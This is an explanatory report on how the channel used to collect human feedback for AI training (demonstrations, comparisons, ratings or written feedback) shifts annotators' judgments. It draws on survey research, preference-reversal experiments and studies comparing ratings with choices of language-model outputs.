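# Mode Effects in Human Judgments of AI: Demonstration, Comparison, Rating and Language

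## The four channels and what a mode effect is

A mode effect is a systematic difference in a person's answers that comes from the form in which they are collected, and not from a change of opinion or from chance. The term comes from survey research, where the same person may report less drinking to an interviewer in person than on a paper form. AI developers have a similar problem, because they train and test language models using judgments of model outputs that they collect from people, called annotators, through several channels. An annotator can produce an example of the right behaviour (a demonstration), rank two or more outputs (a comparison), score one output on a fixed scale (a rating), or say in words what is right or wrong with an output (language feedback). If the same annotator favours one kind of answer through one channel and a different kind through another, the finished model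 will depend in part on which channel the developer chose.

### One patient, two answers

Suppose a nurse working as an annotator receives a message from a patient who has taken ibuprofen for two weeks for back pain, now has a burning stomach, and asks whether to keep taking it. The model has produced two answers. Answer A is four sentences long. It tells the patient to stop the ibuprofen, call a doctor, and go to hospital at once if their stools turn black. Answer B is a page long. It is warm and well organised, explains how such drugs irritate the stomach, lists foods to avoid, and recommends talking to a doctor, but it doesn't mention black stools, which are a sign of internal bleeding.

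For a demonstration, the nurse reads the patient's message without seeing either answer and writes the reply she would want the model to give. Developers then train the model to imitate her by making her words more probable after a message like this one. Because her reply isn't paired with a rejected alternative, it doesn't directly show how much worse another reply would have been. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), much of the first stage of earlier training pipelines relied on hand-written answers like hers.

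For a comparison, the rater reads two outputs, A and B, side by side and marks which she prefers, often on a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so rules out a tie. Developers commonly reduce the mark to "A over B" before training. They use many such records to train a second model, called a reward model, to score the preferred output above the other. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that score well. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert points out that the preferred answer need not be correct, since both answers may be wrong. Comparisons are so dominant in practice that people often take RLHF to mean learning only from preferences.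 Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) criticise this usage as too narrow in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*.

For a rating, the nurse judges each answer on its own, say from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). The thumbs up and thumbs down under a chatbot's reply are a two-point rating. The five-point preference scale also yields a number, but that number orders two outputs, whereas a rating belongs to one. Developers can train a reward model to predict the scores, or they can turn the scores into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one. UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, uses the second method. This conversion assumes that an annotator would have chosen the answer she rated higher. If the nurse gives B a 4 and A, which she finds curt, a 3, yet picks A when she sees both together, the converted data will train the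 reward model to favor B.

She gives language feedback in writing. She may criticise one answer ("never mentions black stools"), give a reason for a choice, ask for a rewrite, or state a general principle ("always name the signs that need a hospital"). Developers can have a model use a critique to revise its answer, or turn the feedback into written standards. HealthBench, a test for medical chatbots, uses such standards. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and reviewers mark whether a response meets it, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. The public can supply principles too. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a model that developers fine-tuned on principles drawn from public input. This model showed lower bias across nine social dimensions than one trained on a developer's own principles, and did equally well on language and mathematics tests.

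Language has to be interpreted before it can be used to train a model, and the interpretation can introduce differences of its own. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 participants in 19 countries ranked four answers to each prompt, explained their choices, and scored and wrote criteria. The company used this material to propose changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. To find where the public disagreed with the document, it had a reasoning model rank the same answers by the Spec. The participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. OpenAI warns that a phrase in the Spec can be read in several ways and that the ranking depends on which model interprets it. A mismatch between people's choices and a written principle may therefore come from the interpretation, even when the annotators were consistent.

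### Telling a mode effect from chance and from selection

In surveys, the mode is the means of collecting answers, such as a face-to-face interview, a telephone call or a web form. *How can the use of different modes of survey data collection introduce bias?* (Tomova, Silverwood and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two consequences of changing the mode. The change can affect how a given person responds, which is the mode effect, and it can affect who responds, which the paper calls mode selection. The paper uses X for the true value of a variable, which nobody observes, and X\* for the value that the survey records. A mode effect changes how X becomes X\*, while selection changes only whose X enters the data.

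Their example of selection on its own is a study of education and internet use. People probably report both about equally accurately in any mode. But frequent internet users and people with more schooling are more likely to answer on the web, so the web answers would differ from those in other modes even if every answer were accurate.

Selection can easily arise in AI data, by item as well as by person. A developer might pay doctors to write demonstrations for the hardest medical questions and have crowdworkers rate answers to the easy ones. If the demonstrations turn out more cautious than the highly rated answers, the reason may be that the doctors are more cautious people or that the hard questions call for more caution, and neither would be a mode effect. The distinction also matters because adjusting for the mode can remove a pure mode effect but, as Tomova and colleagues show, can add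 bias when the things under study also influence which mode people use.

Chance is the other thing to rule out. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, start from the classical model in which a recorded answer equals a true value plus an error. Someone who watched three hours of television a day last week may report two hours on one occasion and four on another. For labelling, they split the error into three parts:

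recorded label = true label + β + ρ + σ

Here β stands for the difficulty of the item, ρ for the annotator's stable tendencies, and σ for variation between occasions. In their examples, an annotator without medical expertise gets a claim about vitamin D wrong on both trials, which illustrates ρ. The same annotator marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true on one trial and false on the next, which illustrates σ. They also extend the model to tasks where the true label may differ from person to person, as it does when the nurse judges how kind an answer sounds.

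None of the three terms depends on the channel. To see where a mode effect would sit, hold the person and the item fixed and let only the channel vary:

X\*(channel) = X + m(channel) + e

X is what the nurse thinks of answer B, m is the shift that the channel produces, and e is chance. If she could rate B afresh many times, e would average out and m would remain. A single clash between her rating and her choice proves little, because she may have been tired. If they clash more often than her inconsistency within each channel can explain, that is evidence of a mode effect, provided she has not changed her mind in between. General severity does not explain such a clash, because an annotator who marks every answer down by a point leaves the order of A and B unchanged. The simple sum works for two sets of ratings but works poorly for a demonstration, which is text rather than a number. Linking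 a demonstration to a rating requires an observation model, a formula for how likely each response in a channel is, given what the person values.

CoVal, a dataset from the same OpenAI project, shows how easily a mode effect can be confused with chance and disagreement between people. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, turned participants' written criteria into scores for answers, then had 982 people rank new answers. People preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The 60% figure cannot serve as an estimate of the gap between what people say and what they choose, because the scores pooled criteria from many participants, some of the people ranking had written none of them, and people disagreed with one another about the answers. Against a single ranking averaged over the crowd, the scores put about 75% of pairs in the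 right order. Averaging cancels much of the individual disagreement and chance, so the improvement suggests that these accounted for a good part of the mismatch between the scores and individual people's choices.

Writing X assumes that the nurse has an opinion of answer B before anyone asks for it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF often relies on this assumption where it does not hold. Some annotators answer with no opinion to report, and others form a preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant. In two datasets, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. These shifts show how much the inconsistent annotators affect the result, but not that they had no views, since removing them also changes whose views count. Ghafouri and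 colleagues expect stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. That may well cover a missing warning about bleeding, but may not cover a warm tone. Where people form their opinion while answering, a channel can shape the opinion itself rather than distort an earlier, truer one.

### Where a channel can enter

Survey researchers look for the causes of mode effects in the mental work of answering. Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski (2000), in *The Psychology of Survey Response*, divide that work into four steps, and Rosenfeld Media's *Survey book of the month, February 2011* (2011) lists the parts of each. In comprehension, people attend to the question and work out what information it seeks. In retrieval, they search memory for relevant material. In judgment, they combine what they recall and fill the gaps. In response, they fit the result to the answer options and may edit it before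 giving it. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, apply the scheme to AI labelling and add that people can return to an earlier step, since the answer options may change how they understand the question. People also cut steps short to save effort, which survey researchers call satisficing.

A channel can affect the first step, understanding the question. Schwarz, Strack and colleagues (1990) note in *The impact of administration mode on response effects in survey measurement* that an interviewer can explain an unclear question, while someone alone with a paper form has to guess its meaning from the rest of the page. Similarly, when the nurse rates how helpful B is, she has to decide what "helpful" means, and annotators may take it to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. When she sees A next to B, she notices at once that they differ in the hospital warning, and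 she may assume the developer wants her to judge that difference.

Mode can have a larger effect on retrieval. Schwarz and colleagues report a study in which people rated their marriage and their life as a whole. The two answers correlated at 0.32 when the question about life came first, and at 0.67 when the question about marriage came first, because the marriage was then fresh in mind. They expect more of this carry-over in interviews, where people have less time to answer, than on paper. AI channels also differ in how much information they show the annotator. The nurse has to remember the black stools herself when she writes a demonstration, but in a comparison she can read about them in answer A. She could leave the warning out of her own reply and still sincerely prefer the answer that includes it. Lambert describes it as a core intuition behind preference data that telling a good answer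 from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one.

At the judgment step, the channel affects what people consider and what they compare it with. The same list of options can get different answers when people read it and when they hear it. *Measurement*, an overview of ageing and self-report, explains that readers think through a written list from the top, which favours early options, while listeners have most time to think about the last option they heard, which favours late ones. An annotator who has just read a very hateful post may also find the next ones mild, a contrast effect that Eckman, Plank and Kreuter expect in labelling too. When the nurse rates B, she may judge it against the answers she scored earlier, whereas in a comparison she judges it against A.

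The format itself limits what people can express at the response step. A five-point rating can't express "excellent except for one dangerous omission", and a scale without a tie forces a preference on someone who has none. Even small changes of format mattered in an experiment by Kern and colleagues, who randomly assigned labellers to five designs of a form for marking tweets as hate speech or offensive language. The share of tweets marked offensive ranged from 52% to 59% across the designs, and the share marked as hate speech from 27% to 34%, according to Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*. Models trained on the different sets of labels differed in accuracy by two or three percentage points. Different people used each design, but random assignment makes selection an unlikely explanation, and all five designs asked for the same kind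 of label. At the last step, editing, the nurse may soften a written critique because she expects someone to read it, which is a case of social desirability bias.

### Where the survey analogy is loose

A survey that moves from telephone to web usually keeps the same questions and changes only the medium, but a developer who moves from ratings to demonstrations changes the task. Schwarz and colleagues concluded in their review that mode influences order effects, the accuracy of recall and socially desirable answers, whereas the effects of question wording and question form seem relatively independent of mode. In their terms, going from a rating to a comparison looks more like a change of question form than a change of mode. "Mode effect" therefore has a wider meaning for AI channels than for surveys, and the size of a gap between telephone and paper does not indicate the size of a gap between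 ratings and comparisons. The survey literature's account of how such gaps arise still applies to AI channels.

Some judgments differ between channels because they are correct answers to different questions. If the nurse writes four sentences and later prefers a longer reply to her own, she has not contradicted herself. Her demonstration shows what she could write in the time she had, and her comparison shows which of two finished texts is better. Metz and colleagues describe a formal approach, due to Jeon and colleagues, that treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. The set contains two texts in a comparison and everything she might have written in a demonstration. A principle stated in language covers many cases, while a choice covers one, so she can believe that medical answers should be brief and still pick the long one for a frightened patient.

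Of the four channels, ratings and comparisons come closest to asking the same question. If the nurse applies the same criterion in both but scores B higher and chooses A, at least one answer does not reflect how she ranks them, and the conflict needs an explanation. But the instructions for the two tasks may still differ. Survey researchers face a milder form of this problem. Schwarz and colleagues cite the statistician Paul Biemer's remark that practical studies of mode actually compare two "systems of data collection", each designed for its own medium, so nobody can tell which feature produced the difference. Annotation projects can likewise change the interface, the pay and the guidelines along with the channel.

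Labelling also differs from a survey in content, length and purpose. Most survey questions are about the respondent, and the questionnaire ends. Annotators, as Eckman, Plank and Kreuter observe, mostly judge something other than themselves, and they work through many similar items, often until they choose to stop. This gives them more time to get bored. A survey estimates what a population thinks, while a developer wants a model that predicts labels for outputs nobody has judged. A consistent error shifts a survey's estimate, but a model can learn such an error from its training data as a pattern and repeat it.

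D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, accept the survey analogy in part, describing RLHF as a hybrid of survey research and content moderation. Developers elicit, filter and aggregate human judgments, as pollsters do, but the result also determines which outputs a model may give, as a platform's moderation rules do. They argue that RLHF, judged as a survey, falls short of established standards on construct validity (whether the answers measure what they are supposed to measure), on defining the population whose views the raters represent, on aggregation and on interpretation. Their evidence is a critical reading of OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documents since 2017, especially on how the company selects and instructs raters. This evidence supports their complaint that outsiders have too little information, but it cannot establish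 how good OpenAI's internal practice is, or any other company's.

Moderation makes mode effects harder to identify. Developers tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour, and they filter out or collapse disagreement. If the nurse's guidelines for comparisons require every medical answer to list emergency signs, her choice of A may reflect that rule, while a demonstration she writes under looser guidelines may be nearer to her own view. The gap between them would then come from the instructions. To check this, an analyst needs the instructions, the interface and a record of who judged which items. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter include much of this in their list of what surveys have and AI pipelines lack: pretests of the form, data on the time spent per item, open reporting of methods, and documentation of how the labellers were chosen. Without such records, an analyst who finds that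 two channels disagree will have little chance of separating a mode effect from mode selection.

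## Why people rate one way and choose another

Around 1970 psychologists found that a person can choose A over B but put a higher price on B when valuing each one alone, which they called a preference reversal. The early experiments used gambles because an experimenter can set the odds and payoffs exactly. In one pair, the safe bet gave 9 chances in 12 of winning $1.10 and 3 in 12 of losing 10 cents. The long shot gave 3 chances in 12 of winning $9.20 and 9 in 12 of losing $2. Each was worth 80 cents on average. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked students which bet they would rather play, and later asked for the most they would pay to play each one. Of 66 students, 40 chose the safe bet and then offered more for the long shot.

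A price, like a rating, is a number given to one option at a time, though in dollars rather than points. The table gives the reversal rates for all the pairs in the three experiments. Each percentage is out of the number of times people chose the bet in question.

| Experiment | People | Price requested | Real money | Chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safe bet higher |
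|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | selling | no | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | buying | no | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | selling | yes | 56% | 11% |

### Ruling out slips and indifference

Careless answers would also produce some conflicts, so Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out how many to expect. Suppose each student has one true order for the two bets and sometimes reports it wrongly. Let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet, r the probability of a slip when choosing, and s the probability of a slip when pricing. Then

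P(choose safe, price long shot higher) = p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s)

P(choose long shot, price safe higher) = pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)s

The matching formulas for consistent answers make it possible to solve for p. The results of the first experiment would require p(1 − p) = 0.295, which is impossible because p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.25. Even at p = 0.5, the nearest possible value, the two kinds of conflict should be equally common, but they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of all responses.

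The students were not indifferent between the bets. They marked the strength of each choice from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and when they chose the safe bet, the average was about 3.1 whether or not they later priced the long shot higher. One man in the third experiment was consistent in both his choices and his prices, but the two ranked the bets in opposite orders. He chose the safe bet on all three occasions. In the interview transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic excerpted, he priced it at 400 points all three times and priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550.

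### Money, practice and markets

Economists suspected that poor experimental method caused the effect. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit it by using real payoffs and controlling for rival explanations, but they reproduced it. Collins and James (2015) describe the effect as robust to those changes of method. Gambling experience doesn't remove it either. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including on bets that lose money on average.

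Market experiments are a more serious challenge to the preference reversal finding. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, compared market and non-market settings and varied the incentives, repetition and feedback. According to Collins and James, the study made reversals less frequent. This would be expected if people learn from mistakes, because in a repeated auction a careless price can lose someone money, and they get another chance to set it. So the frequency of reversals depends on the setting. Annotation is closer to the original experiments than to the auctions, in that an annotator who rates answer B above A and then picks A usually loses nothing and never hears about the conflict.

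### Is the price or the choice out of line?

A reversal can arise in two ways. People's choices may run in a circle, so that they choose the safe bet over the long shot, the long shot over a sum of cash, and the cash over the safe bet. Economists call such choices intransitive. Or people's choices may be consistent with each other, but the prices they put on the bets may imply a different order.

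Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated these possibilities in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990) by also having people choose between each bet and a sum of cash. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $3 and the long shot at $5, and then chooses between each bet and $4. If they take the $4 over the long shot, they have overpriced the long shot, since they said it was worth $5. If they take the safe bet over the $4, they have underpriced the safe bet. Their choices are circular only if they prefer the long shot to the $4 and the $4 to the safe bet. About 10% of the reversals were circular. Overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for nearly two thirds.

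"Overpriced" here means priced too high to be consistent with the person's own choices. The experiment shows that most of the conflict is between prices and choices, not among the choices themselves. It does not establish that choices are the more accurate channel, which is a question for the selection of a reference channel.

### How a channel changes what counts

Psychologists have mostly explained reversals by supposing that people give an attribute more weight in one task than in another. Suppose A leads B by d₁ on one attribute and B leads A by d₂ on a second. A person who gives these attributes weights w₁ and w₂ puts A first when

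w₁d₁ > w₂d₂, or equally when w₁/w₂ > d₂/d₁

If one option is better by d₁ on the first attribute and the other is better by d₂ on the second, people's preference depends on the weights, w₁ and w₂, that they give the two attributes. Changing the channel, for example from rating to choosing, reverses the preference only if it moves w₁/w₂ from one side of d₂/d₁ to the other. A small change in the weights can do this when the options are close overall. If one option is better on both attributes, it stays preferred however the weights change.

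The standard explanation for the results with bets is scale compatibility, meaning that an attribute gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. Someone naming a price in dollars starts from the dollars they could win and adjusts downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. The safe bet's price ends up about right because it needs only a small adjustment, but the long shot's price needs a large one and stays too high. In the first experiment by Lichtenstein and Slovic, selling prices averaged 7 cents below expected value for safe bets and $3.56 above it for long shots. In the second, people set higher prices for the long shot when its prize was larger relative to the safe bet's (a correlation of 0.55 across pairs), but the relative size of the prize had almost no correlation with which bet they chose (−0.03).

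Under this explanation, the reversal rates in the table are a poor guide to how often five-point scores for AI answers will conflict with choices, because those scores are not in dollars. Lichtenstein and Slovic had found earlier that people who rate the attractiveness of a bet attend mainly to the odds, as they do when choosing. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) likewise found that attractiveness ratings and buying prices rank bets differently.

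The prominence effect depends on an attribute's importance rather than its units. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) proposed that the most important attribute counts for more in choice than in matching, a task in which people fill in a missing value to make two options equally good. They described two candidates for a job as a production engineer, for which technical skill mattered more than human relations. The first scored 86 on technical skill and 76 on human relations, and the second scored 78 and 91. Most people who chose between them picked the first. Other participants saw the same candidates with one score missing. If someone answered that the first candidate would need 82 on human relations to match the second, that implied a preference for the second, because the first candidate's real score was 76. The answers typically implied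 this preference.

A likely reason is that people can choose by picking the option that is better on the most important quality, whereas to give a number they have to work out how much of one quality makes up for a lack of another. In 1993, Gregory Fischer and Scott Hawkins extended this idea to qualitative and quantitative tasks in general, and they counted judgments of how strongly someone prefers an option as qualitative. On their view, someone who marks "A much better" should judge the options as they would when choosing, even though developers can store the mark as a number.

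### Judging one thing at a time

Evaluability is about whether people can tell how good something is without seeing an alternative. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary with $10 to $50 to spend. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. One group saw and priced both dictionaries, and two other groups each saw and priced only one. The group that saw both offered more for B, but of the other two groups, the one that saw A offered more.

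A student who sees only B knows that a torn cover is bad but not whether 20,000 entries is a lot, so the price depends largely on the cover. With A alongside, the student can see that B has twice as many entries. Students gave a price in dollars in every condition, so compatibility cannot explain the change. The difference between the two groups that judged separately was weak (p = 0.1), but the shift between separate and joint judgment was strong (p < 0.001). Because different students saw each version, the experiment shows that the average order reversed but not how many individuals would have contradicted themselves. Students were assigned at random, so self-selection into a mode is an unlikely cause of the reversal.

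Hsee then made the effect disappear. Students priced two CD players, one with less sound distortion (0.003% against 0.01%) and one that held more discs (20 against 5). Few people know what a good distortion figure is. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average prices:

| | Better sound | More discs |
|---|---|---|
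| Both seen together | $228 | $204 |
| Each seen alone | $212 | $256 |
| Together, with the usual range of distortion | $222 | $186 |
| Alone, with the usual range of distortion | $222 | $177 |

Once students knew that most players fell between 0.002% and 0.012%, they no longer needed the second machine to interpret the first.

Point ratings can depend on whether raters know the range of possible values. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate an applicant's potential from 0 to 10 based on a score in an unfamiliar exam. Students who knew nothing about the range of scores gave an average of 5.1 to an applicant with 1,100 and 5.8 to one with 1,400. Students who knew that these were the worst and best possible scores gave averages of 3.0 and 8.3. Raters without a reference point may therefore give middling scores to very different things, and a developer could wrongly conclude that the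 raters consider them about equally good.

When people judge options separately, they can even rate a plainly worse one higher. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. The order reversed among people who saw both sets together. Broken pieces are obviously bad, but few people know how many pieces make a generous set.

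Evaluability may also explain part of the original betting result, because people usually choose between bets side by side but price them one at a time. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* describes two experiments that separated the task from the way the bets were shown. People favoured the riskier bets when they saw each bet alone and the safer ones when they saw pairs, whether they were choosing or pricing. If this finding holds, seeing the bets together matters more than the compatibility account suggests.

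Seeing options together can't explain every conflict between ratings and choices. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment by Stephen Nowlis and Itamar Simonson in which everyone saw the same products side by side. People asked to choose one favoured cheaper products, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave, while people who rated how likely they were to buy each one favoured better brands, such as a $179 Panasonic. Nowlis and Simonson argue that choosing suits attributes people can compare directly, like price, while rating suits attributes that mean something on their own, like a brand name. This experiment is the closest one here to an annotator's two tasks, though different people did the choosing and the rating.

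The idea of shifting weights may be too simple. Mellers and colleagues found that their data on bets did not fit two theories of this type. They argue that people combine the information by a different rule in each task. Some of Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants seem to have done this. When pricing, some subtracted a fixed sum from the prize, and others multiplied the prize by the chance of winning and ignored the loss. If the rule changes with the channel, a developer cannot correct ratings just by reweighting a few attributes.

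### Preferences built while answering

In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) asked more broadly in what sense preferences exist if equivalent ways of asking for them produce different rankings. He concluded that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever the task brings to mind. Simon and colleagues (2008) report that other researchers describe stating a preference as closer to architecture than to archaeology, meaning that people build the preference more than they uncover it.

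Reversals alone can't prove the thesis, since someone with a settled view who reports it badly in one channel would also reverse. Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews with 11 people who had reversed in their third experiment give some evidence on both sides. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after the experimenter explained how a trader could exploit the inconsistency by selling them the long shot at their own high price, swapping it for the safe bet they preferred, and buying that back for less. Two refused to change anything and insisted that both answers reflected their true feelings. One participant said his valuation of the long shot changed "because it wasn't being compared with something." Those who gave way quickly may have had a view and reported it carelessly, or may have made one up under pressure. Those who held firm apparently had no single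 order to report.

Constructed preferences need not be arbitrary. In the 1990 experiment, choices were rarely circular, and the price errors were mostly in one direction. The claim that people construct their preferences is most plausible when they have no standard of their own for judging an attribute, such as the number of entries in a music dictionary. It is least plausible when one option is better in every way they can see.

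### What to expect with long texts

The nurse is judging two answers about ibuprofen. Answer A is curt but warns about black stools, while answer B is warm and well organised but omits the warning. When she rates B alone, she sees its warmth and layout at once but may overlook the missing warning, which is easy to notice when A is beside it. Evaluability therefore predicts that many annotators will give B the higher rating when they see each answer alone, but choose A when they see both together. The gap should be smaller for experts who know the warning signs by heart, and for raters who have a checklist or sample answers showing what deserves a 1 and a 5. It should also shrink when an annotator rates several answers to the same message in a row. Hsee and colleagues treat joint and separate judgment as the ends of a continuum, because people remember what they have just seen.

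The effect of length is harder to predict. An annotator may not know whether 400 words is a lot for a given question until she sees a 60-word answer beside it. If so, longer answers should do better in comparisons than in ratings. But someone who has rated hundreds of answers has a sense of the usual length without seeing a second answer. Long answers also have dozens of attributes, while bets have only three or four. An annotator who is too busy to compare two answers point by point may choose based on her overall impression, much as she would when rating.

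Prominence and evaluability make the same prediction when the most important quality is also hard to judge alone. Annotators who care most about accuracy should reward it more in comparisons than in ratings. Compatibility makes the weakest prediction because text quality has no natural unit. The scale's label may have a similar effect to a unit, making a "helpfulness" score depend heavily on how many suggestions an answer makes. On Nowlis and Simonson's account, comparisons should favour details that annotators can compare directly, such as a dose or a warning, while ratings should favour qualities they can judge alone, such as a kind tone.

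Experiments on AI outputs can test these accounts against each other by having the same annotators score two answers shown side by side and then choose one. If the conflicts that appeared under separate rating disappear, the cause was judging each answer alone. If more conflicts remain than the annotators' own inconsistency would produce, that would point to prominence, compatibility or a change in how people combine what they see.

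## Ratings and comparisons of the same AI outputs

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) first drew attention to conflicts between ratings and comparisons of AI answers. The researchers had Alpaca-7B, a small language model, write several answers to each of a large set of instructions. Thirteen crowdworkers rated single answers from 1 to 7, and thirteen others saw answers in pairs and picked the better one or called them equal. Four workers judged each item, and the main analysis pooled three of the four judgments. The researchers then converted the ratings into comparisons and checked these against the second group's choices.

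Ratings and choices gave the same verdict on 40.6% of 500 pairs, which the paper reports as about 60% disagreement. Its full table of results gives more detail. The right-hand column below shows the results expected if ratings and choices were independent and each kept its own share of ties and wins.

| Ratings against choices | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer first in both | 27.3% | 20.4% |
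| Tie in both | 13.3% | 12.6% |
| Tie in one channel only | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| Opposite answers first | 14.2% | 20.4% |

The last row counts strict reversals, where one channel puts A above B and the other puts B above A. They make up 14.2% of all pairs, so outright contradictions are much rarer than one might infer from the 60% figure. Among the pairs where both channels picked a winner, about 34% were reversals, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

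Most of the disagreement comes from ties. The ratings tied on 40.8% of pairs and the choices on 30.9%. Workers rated about 80% of the answers above the midpoint of the scale, so most answers got one of only three scores, while the comparison form included an instruction to use the "equal" option sparingly. A worker can give two answers a 6 and still slightly prefer one of them without contradicting herself.

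Still, the agreement is poor. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (0.406 − 0.331) / (1 − 0.331) ≈ 0.11

Knowing which answer the raters scored higher was therefore little help in predicting which one the other workers would choose.

### What the different annotators mean for the result

Because separate groups did the rating and the comparing, the table can't show that anyone judged the outputs differently when rating than when comparing. Any mode effect is mixed with chance and with differences of taste between two small groups. Bansal and colleagues repeated the analysis with other selections of three workers out of the four, and the result varied with a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points. One odd worker is therefore unlikely to have caused the disagreement, but differences between the two groups still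 could have.

The paper also gives a rough benchmark for disagreement within a single channel. When a fourth worker compared the same pairs, that worker's verdict matched the majority of the other three 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one side said "equal". Scoring the table above the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0/2, or about 63%, so the ratings agreed with the comparisons about as well as a fourth comparison worker did. This benchmark is somewhat lenient because one worker's verdict is noisier than a pooled one, and two pooled panels doing the same task would probably agree more often than 62.7%. There may well be a mode effect, but these data don't establish its size.

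The conflicts also tended to occur on the pairs where chance was most likely to produce them. The ratings of the two answers differed by 1.28 points on average when ratings and choices favoured opposite answers, compared with 1.58 points when they favoured the same answer. The workers who made comparisons also disagreed more with one another on the pairs where ratings and choices conflicted.

In an appendix, the researchers tried a hybrid task in which people saw two answers together and rated both from 1 to 7. The rankings from these scores and from the single ratings disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs, nearly the same rate as for choices. Because both rating tasks used the same scale, this could mean that seeing the answers together matters more than having to choose, as evaluability would predict. It could equally mean that any two rounds of this annotation would disagree on more than half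 of the pairs. A second round of single ratings would have distinguished between these explanations.

Workers in a smaller follow-up explained their judgments, and one case shows how the two tasks can draw attention to different things. The instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling". Both answers broke the rules. Two of the three people who compared them preferred the longer one, and one said it managed "to make a riddle out of it". The raters gave that answer an average of about 2 because it ignored the word limit and other requirements, and gave the shorter one about 4. A fault that both answers share lowers both ratings but does not help people choose between them. The detailed instruction served as a checklist here, so the raters could judge each answer without seeing the other. The paper's abstract describes the opposite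 general pattern, in which raters favour dense answers and comparers favour accuracy, so it would be unwise to draw a rule from these examples.

### Does the choice of channel change the model?

Bansal and colleagues then tested whether the conflict affects training. They had too little human data for this, so they trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 answers and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then judged the selected answers against those of DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of instructions on which the selected answer beat DaVinci-003's, counting a tie as half a win. The table shows the gain in win rate, in percentage points, over an Alpaca answer picked at random.

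| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparison | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| By rating | 5.0 | 4.3 |

Each training method came out ahead under its own kind of evaluation, but the 0.7-point lead in the second row could easily be luck, because a win rate near 40% on 553 instructions has a standard error of about two points. It is safer to conclude that training on comparisons led by 5.9 points when people compared answers, and that this lead vanished when people rated them.

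The pattern was more symmetrical when GPT-3.5-Turbo did the judging and the researchers used a different type of reward model. Training on ratings then won by 47.7% to 42.0% when the outputs were rated, and training on comparisons won by 47.3% to 43.9% when they were compared. The pattern also held when the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons and trained both reward models with the same formula, so the training formula is not the cause. But GPT-3.5-Turbo had also supplied the training judgments, and each reward model may have learned its tendencies in one format. A developer who both trains on comparisons and evaluates by comparison would never see the discrepancy.

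### When the same people do both

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) removed the main weakness of the earlier design. They recruited 33 annotators through a graduate computer science course and used 720 pairs of chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Each annotator rated single answers from 1 to 5 and also compared the same answers in pairs, choosing the better one or saying that neither was better. The two tasks were done at different times and in different orders. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. Two people judged every item, so the data can also be used to measure how often different people agree when both rate or both compare.

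| Verdicts compared | Same verdict | Tie on one side only | Strict reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, rating against choice | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| Two people, both rating | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Two people, both choosing | 59% | 22% | 19% |

People's own ratings and comparisons agreed far better (kappa 0.50) than the two groups of crowdworkers had agreed with each other. This kappa gives partial credit when only one of the two judgments is a tie, but the same credit would raise the crowdworkers' kappa only to about 0.2. Some of the conflict in the earlier study therefore probably came from its annotators or items, not from the difference between rating and comparing.

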